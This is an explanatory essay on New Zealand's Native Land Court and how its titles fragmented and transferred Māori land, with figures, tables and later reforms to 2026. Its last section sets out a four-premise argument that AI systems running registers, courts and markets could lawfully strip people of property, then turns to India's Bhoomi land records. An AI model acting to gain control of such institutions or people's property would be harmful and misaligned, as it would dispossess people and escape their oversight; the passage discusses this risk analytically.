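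In February 1863 the Crown granted Ihaka Takaanini Te Tihi 1,120 acres near Papakura, south of Auckland. He died a year later without a valid will, leaving a daughter, Erina, and two sons, Te Wirihana and Ihaka. His widow asked for an order that the three children succeed him. A cousin, Heta Te Tihi, and other members of the tribe opposed her.

The government published the judgment in April 1867, and it survives in the New Zealand Gazette's *Native Land Compensation Judgments*. Under the 1865 Act, the Court had to follow the law "as nearly as it can be reconciled with Native custom". Chief Judge Fenton took this to mean that English rules should apply unless Māori would find them deeply offensive. He thought it would be "highly prejudicial to allow the tribal tenure to grow up" on land that already had a Crown title, and he found nothing in the evidence to support the tribe's claim.

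Under English law at the time, the elder son would have inherited everything. Fenton refused to apply this rule because he thought Māori would consider it unjust. He gave the three children equal shares as tenants in common, meaning that each held an undivided share.

The judgment does not mention where the children lived. In later cases, too, the Court gave a dead owner's children equal shares whether or not they lived on the land. Custom let an absent family's claim fade, and the Court followed a version of that rule when it first investigated a title. In December 1866, Judge T. H. Smith ruled on claims to confiscated land in south Taranaki, in a decision printed on the same page of the Gazette. He accepted the claims of 40 people who had recently lived on the land and farmed it, and of 79 who had long been absent, but he valued the absentees' claims on a different basis. He rejected claims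 through an ancestor if neither the claimant nor the claimant's parents had ever settled there. A woman whose grandparents had moved away would have got nothing from Smith, but under the Papakura rule she would have inherited a share if they had been named on a Crown grant.

English law limited the number of heirs by choosing one child, and Māori custom limited it by expecting heirs to take part in the life of the community. Fenton's rule had neither limit, so shares could be divided without end. It was, however, fairer to daughters and younger sons than English law, and a residence test would have required the Court to inquire into each family's movements after every death.

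### How quickly shares shrink

If a block starts with *N* owners and every owner in each generation leaves *k* heirs, it has *N* × *k*ⁿ owners after *n* generations. The table shows this for an invented block of 1,000 acres that starts with ten equal owners, with every owner leaving four heirs.

| Generation | Owners | Acres per owner |
|---|---|---|
| First owners | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 160 | 6.25 |
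| 3 | 640 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 10,240 | 0.10 |

Five generations take about 130 years, so a block with a title from the late 1860s would have reached the last row around 2000. A tenth of an acre is about 400 square metres, enough for a house and a small garden, but the owner holds one part in 10,240 of the whole block rather than a particular plot.

The example assumes that every owner marries someone with no share in the block. If owners married only one another, every four children would replace two owners instead of one, and the fifth generation would number 320. Real families fell between these cases. Most also had shares in several blocks, so a person could own a little land in many places but not enough in any of them to live on.

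The official list of owners can also be badly out of date. A dead owner's name stays on the title until the family applies to transfer the share, and the smaller the share, the less reason they have to apply. Scoop's *Whenua law changes help whānau*, a ministerial statement from 2020, lists "people not succeeding to their land interests" among the main obstacles to using Māori land. Anyone who wants to lease such a block has to look for the descendants of owners who may have died decades ago.

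### Too many owners to decide

Economists call property in this condition an anticommons. Many people can block a use and nobody can choose one alone, so the property tends to lie idle. A commons, such as an open fishery, tends to be overused because nobody can keep others out.

Under the 1873 Act, a lease needed the signature of every owner of a block. If a block has 100 owners who decide independently, and each is 99 per cent likely to sign, the chance of getting every signature is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If each is 95 per cent likely to sign, the chance is below 1 per cent. Relatives often decide together, which improves the odds, but an owner who cannot be found has the same effect as one who refuses. Allowing a majority to decide solves much of this problem, but it does not make the shares worth administering. If the 1,000 acres earned a rent of $100 an acre, each of the 10,240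 owners would receive less than $10 a year, which might not cover the cost of finding and paying them.

The undivided shares that had made land easy to sell in the nineteenth century were so fragmented in the twentieth that the land was hard to use. Fragmentation also led to sales, because owners gave up shares more readily when they earned nothing from them. Sometimes it kept land in Māori hands, because buyers could not find enough owners to deal with.

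Fragmented ownership can cause harm even when the owners do not disagree. According to the New Zealand Government's *Protecting whenua Māori without holding whānau back* (2026), some families could not get recovery money after Cyclone Gabrielle in 2023 because nobody had the legal authority to apply on behalf of their land. The same announcement cites an official estimate that Māori land could earn another $2.3 billion a year if it reached its potential. The estimate roughly indicates how much land is underused, but it does not measure the cost of fragmentation, because poor soil, distance and lack of road access would hold back some blocks even if each had a single owner.

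### Landlocked land

Lack of access is especially serious in the Taihape district, where partition landlocked most of the remaining Māori land, mainly between 1886 and 1912. The owners can now reach it only by trespassing, hiring a helicopter or arranging access with a neighbour.

Published figures for the landlocked area differ because researchers worked from different records. The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whenua Karapotia, he Whenua Ngaro* (2024) gives two main calculations. Suzanne Woodley counted 52,780 landlocked hectares, about 73 per cent of the 72,158 hectares of Māori land in the district. John Neal, Jonathan Gwyn and David Alexander found contradictions in the land records and arrived at 57,942 hectares, close to 74 per cent of their own larger total for all Māori land. Dividing their area by Woodley's total would wrongly give 80 per cent. Officials offered a lower figure of 51,017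 hectares, but the Crown's own lawyers advised against relying on it much.

The Crown accepted that more than 70 per cent of the Māori land was landlocked. It noted that the proportion would be nearer to half if the total included general land (ordinary private land) on large farm stations now run by a Māori family. The Waitangi Tribunal reports an estimate that up to about 20 per cent of Māori land is landlocked nationwide.

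Parliament tried several remedies. From 1912 the Court could grant access retrospectively, but on the Tribunal's reading of the law it could not do so across land that had left Māori ownership. The Crown read the law as allowing this if the neighbour consented. Under either reading, the power was almost useless in Taihape, where neighbouring blocks had mostly been sold or leased before 1912. Parliament did not replace it with anything better for over sixty years.

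In 1975 owners of landlocked land gained the right to apply to the Supreme Court for road access across a neighbour's land without the neighbour's permission, but they had to pay for the case and the road and compensate the neighbour. In 1993 Parliament let them apply to the Māori Land Court, which was cheaper, but only if the neighbour agreed. Parliament removed that condition in 2002, and neighbours could appeal to the High Court. Since 2020 the Māori Appellate Court has heard those appeals instead.

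No owners in Taihape have successfully used these laws to gain access to their land. The Tribunal concluded that money, rather than the law, had become the main obstacle. It recommended a Crown fund for which owners would compete, with an independent committee choosing projects after feasibility studies. It accepted that not every small piece of land could have a road. Fragmented ownership makes roads harder to fund, because hundreds of people must raise the money and each will gain very little.

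### Reducing the number of owners

One remedy was consolidation, in which relatives exchanged shares to bring each family's scattered interests into one place. This could produce a workable farm, but it faced the same difficulty of getting many people to agree. Its benefits also could not last under the Papakura rule. If each owner had four heirs, a three-quarters cut in the number of owners would be undone in one generation.

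The exchanges could also cause lasting disputes. In 2025 the Court refused to amend a 1960s consolidation agreement at Tokaanu, on the southern shore of Lake Taupō, according to *Maori Land* (2025) on the law blog nzbloglex. Part of the agreement let the Catholic Church obtain an interest in the land.

The Maori Affairs Act 1953 allowed the Māori Trustee, a government officer, to compulsorily acquire a dead owner's share if it was worth less than £25, which the Act treated as "uneconomic". The heirs received money instead of land, and the Trustee could sell the shares to other Māori. By the third generation, each owner in the invented block had about an acre and a half. At £5 an acre, every share would have been below the limit, so the law would have applied to every family in the block, not just to a few people with tiny leftover shares.

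There was a practical case for consolidating small shares. A share worth £20 produced almost no income, and one farmer could do more with fifty such shares than fifty owners could do separately. But the £20 reflected only the share's value as farmland. For many Māori, a share was also proof of descent from the ancestors who had lived there, and it gave them a right to be heard about the land. Relatives who sold willingly could weigh that loss against the money, but heirs under the 1953 Act had no such choice, and those with the smallest shares lost their connection to the land.

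In 1967 Parliament widened the Māori Trustee's powers. It also reclassified Māori land with four or fewer owners as ordinary European land without needing the owners' consent, removing it from the protection of Māori land law. Māori protested strongly, and Parliament abolished the compulsory purchase of small shares in 1974.

### The 1993 Act

Te Ture Whenua Maori Act 1993, which still governs Māori land, is mainly intended to keep the land with its owners and their descendants and to help them use it. People holding at least 75 per cent of the shares in a block of Māori freehold land must agree before it can be sold. Relatives and others with a customary connection to the land have the first right to buy, and the Court must confirm the sale. A single owner can transfer a share only to people in this group.

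In a block with a hundred equal owners, a buyer would now need 75 signatures, so 26 owners could stop the sale. The buyer could not start by buying a few shares and having them partitioned off, because outsiders ordinarily cannot buy shares at all. The 75 per cent is measured against all shares, including those of owners who have died or cannot be found. If these owners hold more than a quarter of the shares, the block cannot be sold even if everyone else agrees. The rule helps owners keep the land, but it would be unfair to those who had good reason to sell and could not find their co-owners.

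Under the Act, the children of an owner who dies without a will still inherit equally, but families can stop dividing their shares by forming a *whānau* (extended family) trust. The family places its shares in a trust named after an ancestor, and trustees use the income for all the ancestor's descendants. If the ten original owners of the 1,000 acres had each set up such a trust, the title would still list ten shareholdings, however many descendants there were. The descendants keep their connection to the land but give up shares that they could have managed or passed on themselves. They also depend on the trustees, as hapū once depended on the ten owners named on a certificate, but the Court can enforce the trustees' duties.

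Other bodies manage whole blocks. The trustees of an ahu whenua trust manage the land for all its owners, so a farmer who wants a lease can deal with a few people. A Māori incorporation holds the land itself, and the owners become its shareholders. Incorporations are the modern form of bodies that Parliament first allowed in 1894. The Māori Land Court's *Māori Land Update* (2025) lists 5,780 ahu whenua trusts, 148 incorporations and 12,247 whānau trusts.

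Trusts, incorporations and similar structures make it easier to reach decisions, even where the number of owners keeps growing. They cover 86 per cent of the area in the Māori Land Court's figures but only 11,711 of 28,181 blocks. Blocks with a structure average about 109 hectares and 211 owners, and the rest average about 13 hectares and 41 owners. Owners have probably set up structures where the land could earn enough to pay for the administration. In Northland, where blocks are smaller, 39 per cent of the area has no structure.

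### The reform that failed

The most ambitious attempt to replace the 1993 Act began with an expert panel's review in June 2012 and led to a Bill in April 2016 (Love, 2016, *Review of Te Ture Whenua Māori Act 1993*). Te Ururoa Flavell, the minister for Māori development and co-leader of the Māori Party, sponsored the Bill. It would have let owners make more decisions without going to the Court, and on many matters the owners who voted could have decided for everyone.

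Supporters of counting only the votes cast had a serious argument that a block with many absent or dead owners cannot make decisions if the law treats people who never vote as objectors. But owners who stay away may not know about the vote, and Māori had experienced this under the 1909 Act, when a meeting of five owners could sell a whole block. Many critics also saw the Court as a protection, despite its history, and wanted to keep a judge's power to examine decisions before they took effect.

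The Waitangi Tribunal's 2016 report on the reform found that the Crown would breach the Treaty if it went ahead without properly informed, broadly based support from Māori. The government changed parts of the Bill but did not win that support, and it had not passed the Bill by the 2017 election. The Māori Party lost all its seats, and the new Labour-led government abandoned the Bill that December. The Bill failed partly because of the election, but it was vulnerable because so many landowners distrusted a change that the government had designed for them.

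Labour made narrower changes in 2020, including a simpler process for undisputed inheritances. Some of these took a long time to come into force. Cabinet was still considering a commencement order for the Act in March 2026, according to *Te Ture Whenua Maori (Succession, Dispute Resolution, and Related Matters) Amendment Act* (2026), a set of papers released by Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development.

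### Māori freehold land in 2026

According to the latest annual figures, for June 2025, Māori freehold land covers 1,412,171 hectares in 27,703 titles, about 5 per cent of New Zealand. Customary land, which covered almost the whole country in 1840, has shrunk to 1,204 hectares in 39 titles.

The Māori Land Court reports an average of 111 owners per block. It prints the total number of ownership records as "3,136.458", which must be a misprint for 3,136,458, since 28,181 blocks with 111 owners each would give about 3.1 million. The average is approximate because it comes from the table of management structures, where the blocks add up to 1.48 million hectares. This is more than the official total for freehold land, and the Court does not explain the difference.

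The three million records overstate the number of living owners, because an owner with shares in ten blocks appears ten times and many of the people named are dead. The 2023 census counted just under a million people of Māori descent in New Zealand. The average record corresponds to a little under half a hectare. This is much more than a fifth-generation share in the invented block, partly because many owners descend from several of the people on the original title.

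The Māori Land Court's *Māori land data* page describes Pātaka Whenua, the Court's online record, where owners can look up their land. The page doesn't say whether the state guarantees the list of owners, as it guarantees the ordinary land register. When there is a mistake, the ordinary register usually protects an honest buyer, as it did the Assets Company, whereas the 1993 Act allows the chief judge to amend a Court order that rested on a mistake, so a relative wrongly left out of a succession may be able to recover the share itself. In June 2025 the Court had 220 blocks, covering 5,202 hectares, under internal review.

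The Māori Trustee still has a large role, but now administers land on behalf of its owners. The Trustee's office looked after 77,176 hectares and held 336 meetings of owners in 2025, according to Te Tumu Paeroa's *Te Purongo a Tau Annual Report 2025 now available*.

The government consulted on further changes to the 1993 Act from 31 March to 23 May 2025, according to Te Puni Kōkiri's *Public consultation on Te Ture Whenua Maori Act 1993* (2025). On 24 September 2026 it announced that Cabinet had agreed to twelve amendments. Owners could choose a new management structure, modelled on the trust that manages land for the descendants of Wi Pere, and would then need the Court's approval less often. Land without a trust could qualify for emergency funding. Adopted people could inherit from their birth parents, so adoption would no longer cut them off from ancestral land. This change would add heirs,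 and the announcement includes nothing that would limit their number.

The new structure would be voluntary, and the New Zealand Government says the protections against sale will remain, which answers two of the main objections to the 2016 Bill. New Zealand Parliament's *Post-settlement Governance Entities (Exemption from Jurisdiction of Māori Land Court) Bill* (2026), a separate Bill published in June, would exempt certain bodies that hold Treaty settlement land from the Court's supervision.

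Officials still had to draft the Bill containing the twelve amendments when New Zealand voted in November 2026. The election produced no clear winner, and Oliver (2026) reported in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* on 30 November that the country was unlikely to have a new government before the new year.

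## How much of the Māori land loss the Court explains

Māori owned almost all of New Zealand's 66 million acres in 1840 and today hold about 3.5 million as Māori freehold land. The Court cannot have caused most of this loss, because the Crown had bought about two-thirds of the country before the Court began its main work. But Māori still had some 22 million acres in 1865, nearly all in the North Island, and roughly 15 million of those passed to the Crown or settlers after the Court had issued a title. It is harder to say how much of that land Māori would have sold under any system, and whether Parliament set up the Court to get it.

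### The totals

Most of the figures in this table come from Ward, who measured some of them from maps made for a historical atlas in 1940. The last column's figures for 1865 to 1900 cover only the North Island.

| Period | How the land left Māori ownership | Acres | Māori land at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1840 | | | about 66 million |
| 1840–1865 | Crown purchase under pre-emption, South Island | 34 to 37 million | very little there |
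| 1840–1865 | Crown purchase under pre-emption, North Island | over 7 million | about 22 million |
| From 1863 | Confiscation, land the Crown kept | about 2.4 million | |
| From 1863 | Confiscation, land the Crown returned and Māori later sold | perhaps 1 million | |
| 1865–1890 | Purchase after a Court title | about 8 million | 11.6 million |
| 1890–1899 | Purchase after a Court title | about 3 million | 7.5 to 8 million |
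| 1900–1930 | Purchase after a Court title | nearly 4 million | |
| From 1864 | Public works | no total | |
| 2025 | | | 3.5 million (whole country) |

Ward gives the South Island's area as 34 million acres in one place, but the districts he measured there add up to 37.6 million. Using the larger area brings purchases under pre-emption to about 44 million acres, which fits the figure of two-thirds of the country in Tupu.nz's *History of Māori land*, a guide for landowners. Settlers' purchases before 1840 hardly change the total. *Conquest by Contract* (Banner 2000), a study of how the law shaped the land market, reports that buyers claimed 9.3 million acres and that government commissioners upheld only 468,000.

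Confiscation took less land but was concentrated in a few districts. Ward estimates that the Crown confiscated 3.8 million acres during and after the wars and returned about 1.4 million of them. Tupu.nz gives a lower total of 1.3 million hectares, or 3.2 million acres. The Māori share of land in Waikato fell from 91 per cent in 1860 to 17 per cent in 1890, and confiscation accounts for much of that fall.

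Ward gives no total for land taken for public works such as roads and railways. The Crown has accepted that it often took Māori land rather than settlers' land because it owed less compensation, or none, or could avoid paying. Court titles made these takings easier. In the twentieth century, a council that wanted land with many listed owners could deal with the Māori Trustee or a land board, and the owners often found out only afterwards.

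Subtracting every later purchase and confiscation in the table from the 22 million acres of 1865 leaves about 3.6 million, almost exactly what remains, though the match is partly luck because the sum omits public works and sales after 1930. Ward's maps also show only 2.8 million acres of Māori land in the North Island in 1939, which seems to be less than Māori own there now, so the maps probably omit some. An error of half a million acres would not change the main result. Purchases after a Court title account for about a quarter of all the land Māori lost after 1840, and about four-fifths of what they lost after 1865. The Crown was often the buyer in the later period too. The historian Michael Belgrave's figures for Auckland suggest that it acquired about two-thirds of the land sold after a Court title, and settlers the rest.

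### Before and after the Court

Māori land changed hands fastest before the Court existed. According to Banner, the Crown acquired 32.6 million acres between 1846 and 1853, at an average of less than a halfpenny an acre. Most of this was in the South Island, where fewer than 3,000 Māori lived on some 30 million acres and customary title did not protect them from a determined buyer.

Average land purchases in the North Island were similar before and after 1865. The Crown bought about 280,000 acres a year in the 25 years to 1865, and Crown and private buyers together acquired about 320,000 acres a year with Court titles over the next 25 years. But sales did not continue at the earlier pace right up to 1865. By 1860 many North Island tribes had agreed to refuse sales, and Banner finds that selling had almost ceased, so the Court reopened a market that Māori had nearly closed. In the 1860s the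 Crown also fought several of the tribes that had refused, and settlers, who would have pressed for land under any law, came to outnumber Māori.

Some districts entered the system much later than others, which allows a rough comparison. This table shows the percentage of each district that Māori owned, based on Ward's measurements.

| District | 1860 | 1890 | 1910 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauraki | 90 | 37 | 12 | 1 |
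| Gisborne–East Coast | 100 | 54 | 38 | 21 |
| Whanganui | 91 | 48 | 40 | 20 |
| King Country | 95 | 81 | 47 | 13 |
| Te Urewera | 100 | 85 | 72 | 11 |

The Court was hearing claims to Hauraki land by 1865 but began work in the King Country only in 1886. In 1890 King Country Māori still held 81 per cent of their district, more than twice the proportion that Māori still held in Hauraki. Over the next twenty years, King Country Māori lost about 850,000 acres. The timing suggests that the Court mattered, but the railway and government money for buying land arrived in the King Country at the same time. Before 1886 the district's leaders had kept out surveyors and buyers as well as judges, so the comparison cannot isolate the Court's effect.

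Te Urewera helps to separate the effect of the Court from the effect of the kind of title it issued. Commissioners largely replaced the Court there, but the Crown could still buy individual shares, and most of the loss came after 1910. A list of individual owners was enough to make the land easy to buy, whether the Court or commissioners drew it up.

The Taihape district provides rare evidence of how much land Māori would have sold if their leaders had decided. The Crown indicated that it needed about 100,000 acres of the Awarua and Motukawa blocks for the railway and the settlements beside it, and the leaders were collectively willing to sell that much. The Crown bought about 200,000 acres. If the same ratio had held everywhere, collective control would have kept about half of the land sold after a Court title in Māori hands. But this is one case, and the Crown wanted land beside a new railway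 more than it wanted most land.

Ward finds a similar pattern nationally. He writes that whenever Māori could control alienation collectively, sales slowed markedly or stopped, and the government then found a way around it. His examples include the refusals of the 1850s and the land councils of 1900. The land councils are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Crown had also agreed to stop buying in 1899.

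### Allotment in the United States, and Fiji

In *Preparing to Be Colonized* (2005), Banner compares the Court with the Dawes Act of 1887, under which the United States divided tribal reservations into parcels for individual American Indians, a policy known as allotment. Tribes held about 138 million acres when Congress passed the Act and about 48 million when it ended allotment in 1934. Much of the loss was land that the government declared surplus after handing out the parcels, and the Court's procedure had no equivalent. But American Indians who received parcels each had a marked piece of ground, which most Māori owners did not, and many still lost it once the restrictions on sale ended. Giving each Māori family a separate farm might therefore have slowed the loss without preventing it.

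An official inquiry into customary title did not have to end in mass sales. In Fiji, Britain also set up an institution to reallocate property rights, but it rejected most settlers' land claims and returned the bulk of the land to Fijians. Ward notes the irony that it did so largely in reaction to what had happened in New Zealand. The main political difference was that the British government set land policy in Fiji, whereas by 1865 New Zealand's settlers had their own ministers in charge of Māori affairs.

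### The rules of the market and the price

Māori sold tens of millions of acres in formal transactions, yet by the early twentieth century they were nearly as poor as peoples whose land colonists had seized. Banner argues that this was partly because the colonial government repeatedly chose laws that kept down the price of Māori land. In his view, a market consists of laws about who may buy, who may sell and who pays the costs. He accepts some truth in the views of many settlers, who thought that Māori had bargained badly or wasted the money, and of recent historians, who have tended to blame dishonest buyers. But he argues that Māori would still have been much poorer if every buyer had been honest and every seller careful.

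The rule about buyers mattered because competition protects a seller who lacks information. An owner who doesn't know that his land will be worth ten times as much in a decade can still get a good price if several buyers who do know bid against one another. A sole buyer can keep the whole difference between what the land is worth and what the owner believes it is worth. By 1844 the colonial government had paid a little over £4,000 for Māori land and received more than £40,000 from its own land sales.

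Banner calculates that private buyers in Hawke's Bay paid about 27 times as much per acre as the Crown had. The Crown bought about 1.5 million acres there between 1851 and 1862 at a little over sixpence an acre, while private buyers paid almost 14 shillings an acre for 145,233 acres between 1865 and 1873. The Crown's monopoly probably explains only part of this gap, because private buyers could choose the best land, such as the Heretaunga plain, and bought it when settlement was further advanced. Prices from the same years are a better guide. From 1871 to 1884 the government paid slightly over three shillings an acre, 53 per cent of the private price. Differences in the land may explain some of this gap too, but it suggests that the monopoly roughly halved the price, which is still a large transfer of wealth.

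The government could pay so little because it had regained much of its old power to exclude other buyers. From 1871 it could bar them from land it wanted for goldmining, settlements or railways by publishing a notice, and from 1877 it could do so for any purpose. In some districts officials also let storekeepers supply Māori owners on government credit, under a system called *raihana*, from the English word "ration". These owners then owed money to the only buyer the law allowed, so they could neither sell to someone else to clear the debt nor wait for a better offer.

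Banner also explains why Māori managed to restrict sales in the 1850s and then failed. Agreements among sellers to hold back usually collapse because scarcity raises the price, which tempts each member to sell. Under pre-emption, the Crown would not pay more however scarce land became, so members of the King movement had little reason to break ranks. Custom also let a sizeable minority block a sale. In 1865 Parliament gave owners a reason to break ranks by letting private buyers back in, and made it possible by allowing a single claimant to bring land to the Court.

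Banner uses an imaginary block with 500 owners to show how one owner could force the rest to sell. That owner leases his interest to a settler. English law lets the settler graze cattle over the whole block, and the other 499 have no legal remedy. They can either put up with him without payment or sell to him. Banner admits that the example is simplified, and it does not quite fit the ten-owner limit of 1865 or the 1873 rule that every owner had to agree to a lease. But he argues that after 1873 a settler could put his cattle on the land first and collect the signatures afterwards.

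The argument is persuasive about prices, though his figures cannot show how much less Māori would have sold under other rules. The law itself allowed the sales, so the argument also helps explain why Richmond found little fraud in Hawke's Bay in 1873 even though so many people had lost their land there.

### Whether Parliament wanted the land sold

In 1870 Henry Sewell, who had been attorney-general when Parliament passed the 1862 Act, told the Legislative Council that the land laws had two great objects. The first was to bring most of the Māori land in the North Island within reach of colonisation. The second was what he called detribalisation, the destruction of the communal system on which Māori society rested, because he saw that system as a barrier to absorbing Māori into settler society. T. W. Lewis, who had been the senior official of the Native Department for more than a decade, told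 the 1891 commission that the whole object of the Court had been "to enable alienation for settlement" and that, if it did not achieve this, Māori would be better off under their own customs.

Other statements from the time describe the Court as a benefit to Māori. Bell had promised in 1862 that they would obtain the full value of their land, and Parliament later passed laws against fraud and landlessness but gave those laws little support. In 1886 Fenton told the parliamentary inquiry into Ōwhāoko that if he had foreseen the results in 1865 he would have said, "Let colonisation go to the wall". He was defending his own conduct, and some historians dismiss his regret as insincere. He also told the inquiry that the whole theory of the 1862 Act was to put an end to communal ownership. The two remarks are consistent if he wanted to abolish tribal title but did not expect Māori to lose so much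 land.

Historians disagree about how to weigh this evidence. David Williams, a legal historian whose 1999 book on the Court is titled with a Māori phrase meaning "the land-taking court", argues that the Crown created it as an instrument of its policy of acquiring land and breaking up tribal ownership. Ward similarly calls the Court the principal instrument for transferring the North Island to settlers, "just as the legislation of 1862 and 1865 had intended". But he also writes that many Māori sold eagerly, and that debt, need and the wish to raise capital played a part.

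Richard Boast gives the Court a smaller role. In passages that Crown Law quotes in its 2021 submissions to the Taihape inquiry, he attributes the changes in Māori society to global economic forces, with the Court as one agent among others. If the Court was an "engine of destruction" for tribal tenure, as the Māori scholar Hugh Kawharu put it, Boast thinks it was "a very inefficient engine". Settlers complained constantly about its delays and unreliable titles. This is a fair point about how the Court performed, but it is weaker evidence about its purpose, because buyers who wanted land quickly would also complain about a slow court. Carpenter's view that politicians expected the ten named owners to act as trustees would make the purpose of the 1865 Act more benign.

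The government's later decisions are better evidence than speeches from the 1860s, because by then ministers knew the titles' effects. Official inquiries had criticised the system by 1873, and the Rees and Carroll commission condemned it in 1891. Three years later Robert Stout, the former premier, told Parliament that the Treaty had been violated "bit by bit". Yet that year Parliament restored the Crown's monopoly and kept individual shares. Ward attributes this partly to settlers' determination to own farms rather than rent them from Māori. Harry Atkinson, several times premier, had campaigned in 1886 against leaving Māori more land than they needed for "an ample living". The government also had a financial motive, because sales of former Māori land had paid for most of the colony's public building.

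Politicians also feared that reform would unsettle existing titles. In the late 1880s a parliamentary committee wrote that if it gave weight to the complaints of Māori whom the Court had left out, no title in the country would be "worth the paper it is written on". There is strong evidence that Parliament wanted Māori land to be saleable and tribal ownership to end. There is much less evidence that it set out in 1865 to leave Māori almost landless, but from at least the 1890s governments knew that their land laws were having this effect and kept buying Māori land.

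### The Crown's concessions

Crown Law accepts much of this. In its submissions, it describes the Crown's overriding objective from the 1870s to 1900 as economic development, including settlement, and says that a key purpose of the Court was to convert tenure so that people could trade in land. But it denies that opening land to settlers was the only purpose. It says the governments of the time also believed they were treating Māori equally by letting them deal with their land as Europeans could, and that somebody had to settle competing claims. In an earlier inquiry, a panel of Crown, claimant and independent historians generally agreed that selling customary land required some kind of court, tribunal or rūnanga (council) to decide who owned it.

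Two of the Crown's concessions about the land laws are central to the debate. It concedes that individual title made the land of Taihape iwi and hapū more vulnerable to fragmentation, partition and alienation, and that it breached the Treaty by failing to protect tribal structures from the consequences. It also concedes that it breached the Treaty by failing to provide an effective collective title before 1894. The Crown acknowledges that it did not consult Taihape Māori before introducing the Acts and did not always hold the Court to the same standards as other courts. It concedes that it failed to meet the high standards required of a privileged buyer in its purchases at Awarua and Motukawa.

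Thirty years after the first application to the Court in the Taihape district, buyers had acquired about 70 per cent of the better land, and Māori owned less than half of the district. Māori own less than 15 per cent of it today.

Much of the research behind this debate exists because Māori brought claims. The Crown's concessions carry weight because they went against its own interest. The inquiries have also assembled detailed evidence about particular blocks, with experts on each side to check the other's work. But the Tribunal has to decide whether the Crown broke its promises, not how much land Māori would have sold under a different law, so neither side has much reason to estimate that amount.

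According to some evidence for the claimants, Taihape Māori were forced into the Court after people outside the district had committed their land. Crown Law replies that Utiku Potaka, the Ngāti Hauiti leader, supported the first application in the south and led the survey party, and that the plan to survey and lease Ōwhāoko came out of a large meeting in 1871. Both accounts may be partly right, because Taihape Māori could have planned carefully within a system they did not choose.

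Some useful questions get little attention. Hiraka Te Rango's committee at Ōwhāoko, for example, might show whether collective management could have worked under the existing law, but Crown Law notes that no expert witness researched it in any depth. Ward acknowledges similar limits in his own survey. The Tribunal did not commission new general reports on the nineteenth-century Court or on confiscation, and he says that no historian covering all of colonial history in twelve months could vouch for every detail.

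### Land loss and wellbeing today

Rowan Thom and Arthur Grimes tested whether land loss still affects Māori. For each iwi or group of related iwi in the North Island, they calculated how much of its traditional territory remained Māori land at several dates between 1864 and 2017, and recorded whether the Crown had confiscated any of that territory. They compared the results with 5,548 people's answers to a 2018 government survey of Māori wellbeing. By 2017, three-quarters of the groups held less than 12.5 per cent of their territory as Māori land, and a quarter held less than 2.7 per cent.

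The amount of land a group still had in 1890 or 1910 predicted the cultural answers best. In 1910, a group at the lower quartile had kept 6 per cent of its territory, and one at the upper quartile had kept 30.7 per cent. Moving from the lower figure to the higher was associated with an increase of 1.6 percentage points in the share of people who speak Māori well, 2.8 points in the share who had visited an ancestral marae (a communal meeting place) in the past year, and 1.8 points in the share who considered Māori culture important. Scimex's *Māori land loss continues to affect wellbeing* summarises the study as finding that groups that kept more land had stronger ties to language and marae.

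Smoking followed a different pattern. According to RNZ's *Link between land confiscation and smoking rates*, iwi that had suffered confiscation had a smoking rate 2.6 points higher than that of other iwi. The proportion of land an iwi had kept made no significant difference to its smoking rate.

A connection with land loss seems likely, and Grimes told RNZ that the results were so strong that it was "very hard to refute", but the differences are small and the study cannot show that land loss caused all of them. In Ward's figures, the districts where Māori kept the most land in 1910 were remote, such as Te Urewera and the King Country, and distance from settlers would itself have helped the language survive. The researchers also tested five outcomes against land figures from several dates, which increases the chance that some of the links are coincidental.

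The study also cannot measure the Court's effect, because the land an iwi had left in 1910 depended on pre-emption purchases and confiscation as well as Court titles. The result for smoking suggests that how an iwi lost its land may matter as well as how much it lost. To test this for the Court, researchers would need to know how much land each iwi lost through sales of individual shares.

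## The Court as a precedent for human property in registers run by AI systems

Most of the land that left Māori ownership after 1865 went through sales that the law allowed. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether people in general could lose their property to AI systems just as lawfully, and the New Zealand history suggests an argument that they could. The argument has no single author. Irwin and White discuss Māori land injustice and AI together in a published dialogue, but they are mainly concerned with colonialism and Māori ways of dealing with power. Writers who ask what would become of human property mostly use other history, such as the colonisation of Tasmania or the decline of the landed aristocracy. The argument has four premises:

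1. Property is safe only in the form that the official register records.
2. A procedure with the same rules for everyone favours whoever can best write, work and pay for it.
3. Owners can then lose their property through sale, debt and inheritance, without anyone seizing it.
4. AI systems may come to run the registers, courts and markets on which ownership depends.

If all four are true, people could lose most of what they own to AI systems, or to whoever controls them, without anyone breaking the law.

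The premises about registers, procedures and lawful loss come from the Court's history. Families with good rights under custom lost them when judges left their names off a title, and using the Court's rules well took money and months away from home. One country's history cannot establish a general rule, so each premise needs evidence from elsewhere.

### Land records in India and Brazil

The Indian state of Karnataka launched Bhoomi, its database of land records, in 2000. Until then, some 9,000 village accountants had kept the records by hand. In *Bhoomi*, Chawla, the state's secretary for e-governance, reports that the government computerised 20 million records belonging to 6.7 million farmers. He presents the project as a way to take discretion away from local officials and help citizens challenge arbitrary decisions. *The Ground Reality* (Sukumaran, 2025) reports that by 2025 the state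 was making 67 per cent of a year's updates without manual intervention.

Karnataka put its existing land records into a computer database, Bhoomi, which made any old injustice in them harder to dislodge, whereas the Court had converted one kind of right into another. India TV reports the case of Yashoda Puttappa, a land rights activist whose family had spent six decades trying to recover four acres. She said that a wealthy upper-caste neighbour took the land from her grandfather in the 1940s as supposed repayment of a loan. Bhoomi lists the neighbour as the owner. Puttappa thought that the database would prevent new disputes because it made documents harder to forge, but that it also made old land grabs look legitimate. Chief Judge Fenton's 1840 rule had a similar effect on conquests made before that date.

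But the database also helped some people who had lost land. In 2004 Goutham Venki and about a dozen others from his community of migrant stoneworkers went to a Bhoomi office and looked up land that a powerful landlord had taken from his great-grandfather. India TV reports that this openness helped him fight to get it back. A local Communist Party leader, G. N. Nagaraj, called Bhoomi wonderful software but of very limited help, because criminals could still pressure the officials who typed in the records. Chawla agreed that sellers' witnesses and officials could take bribes.

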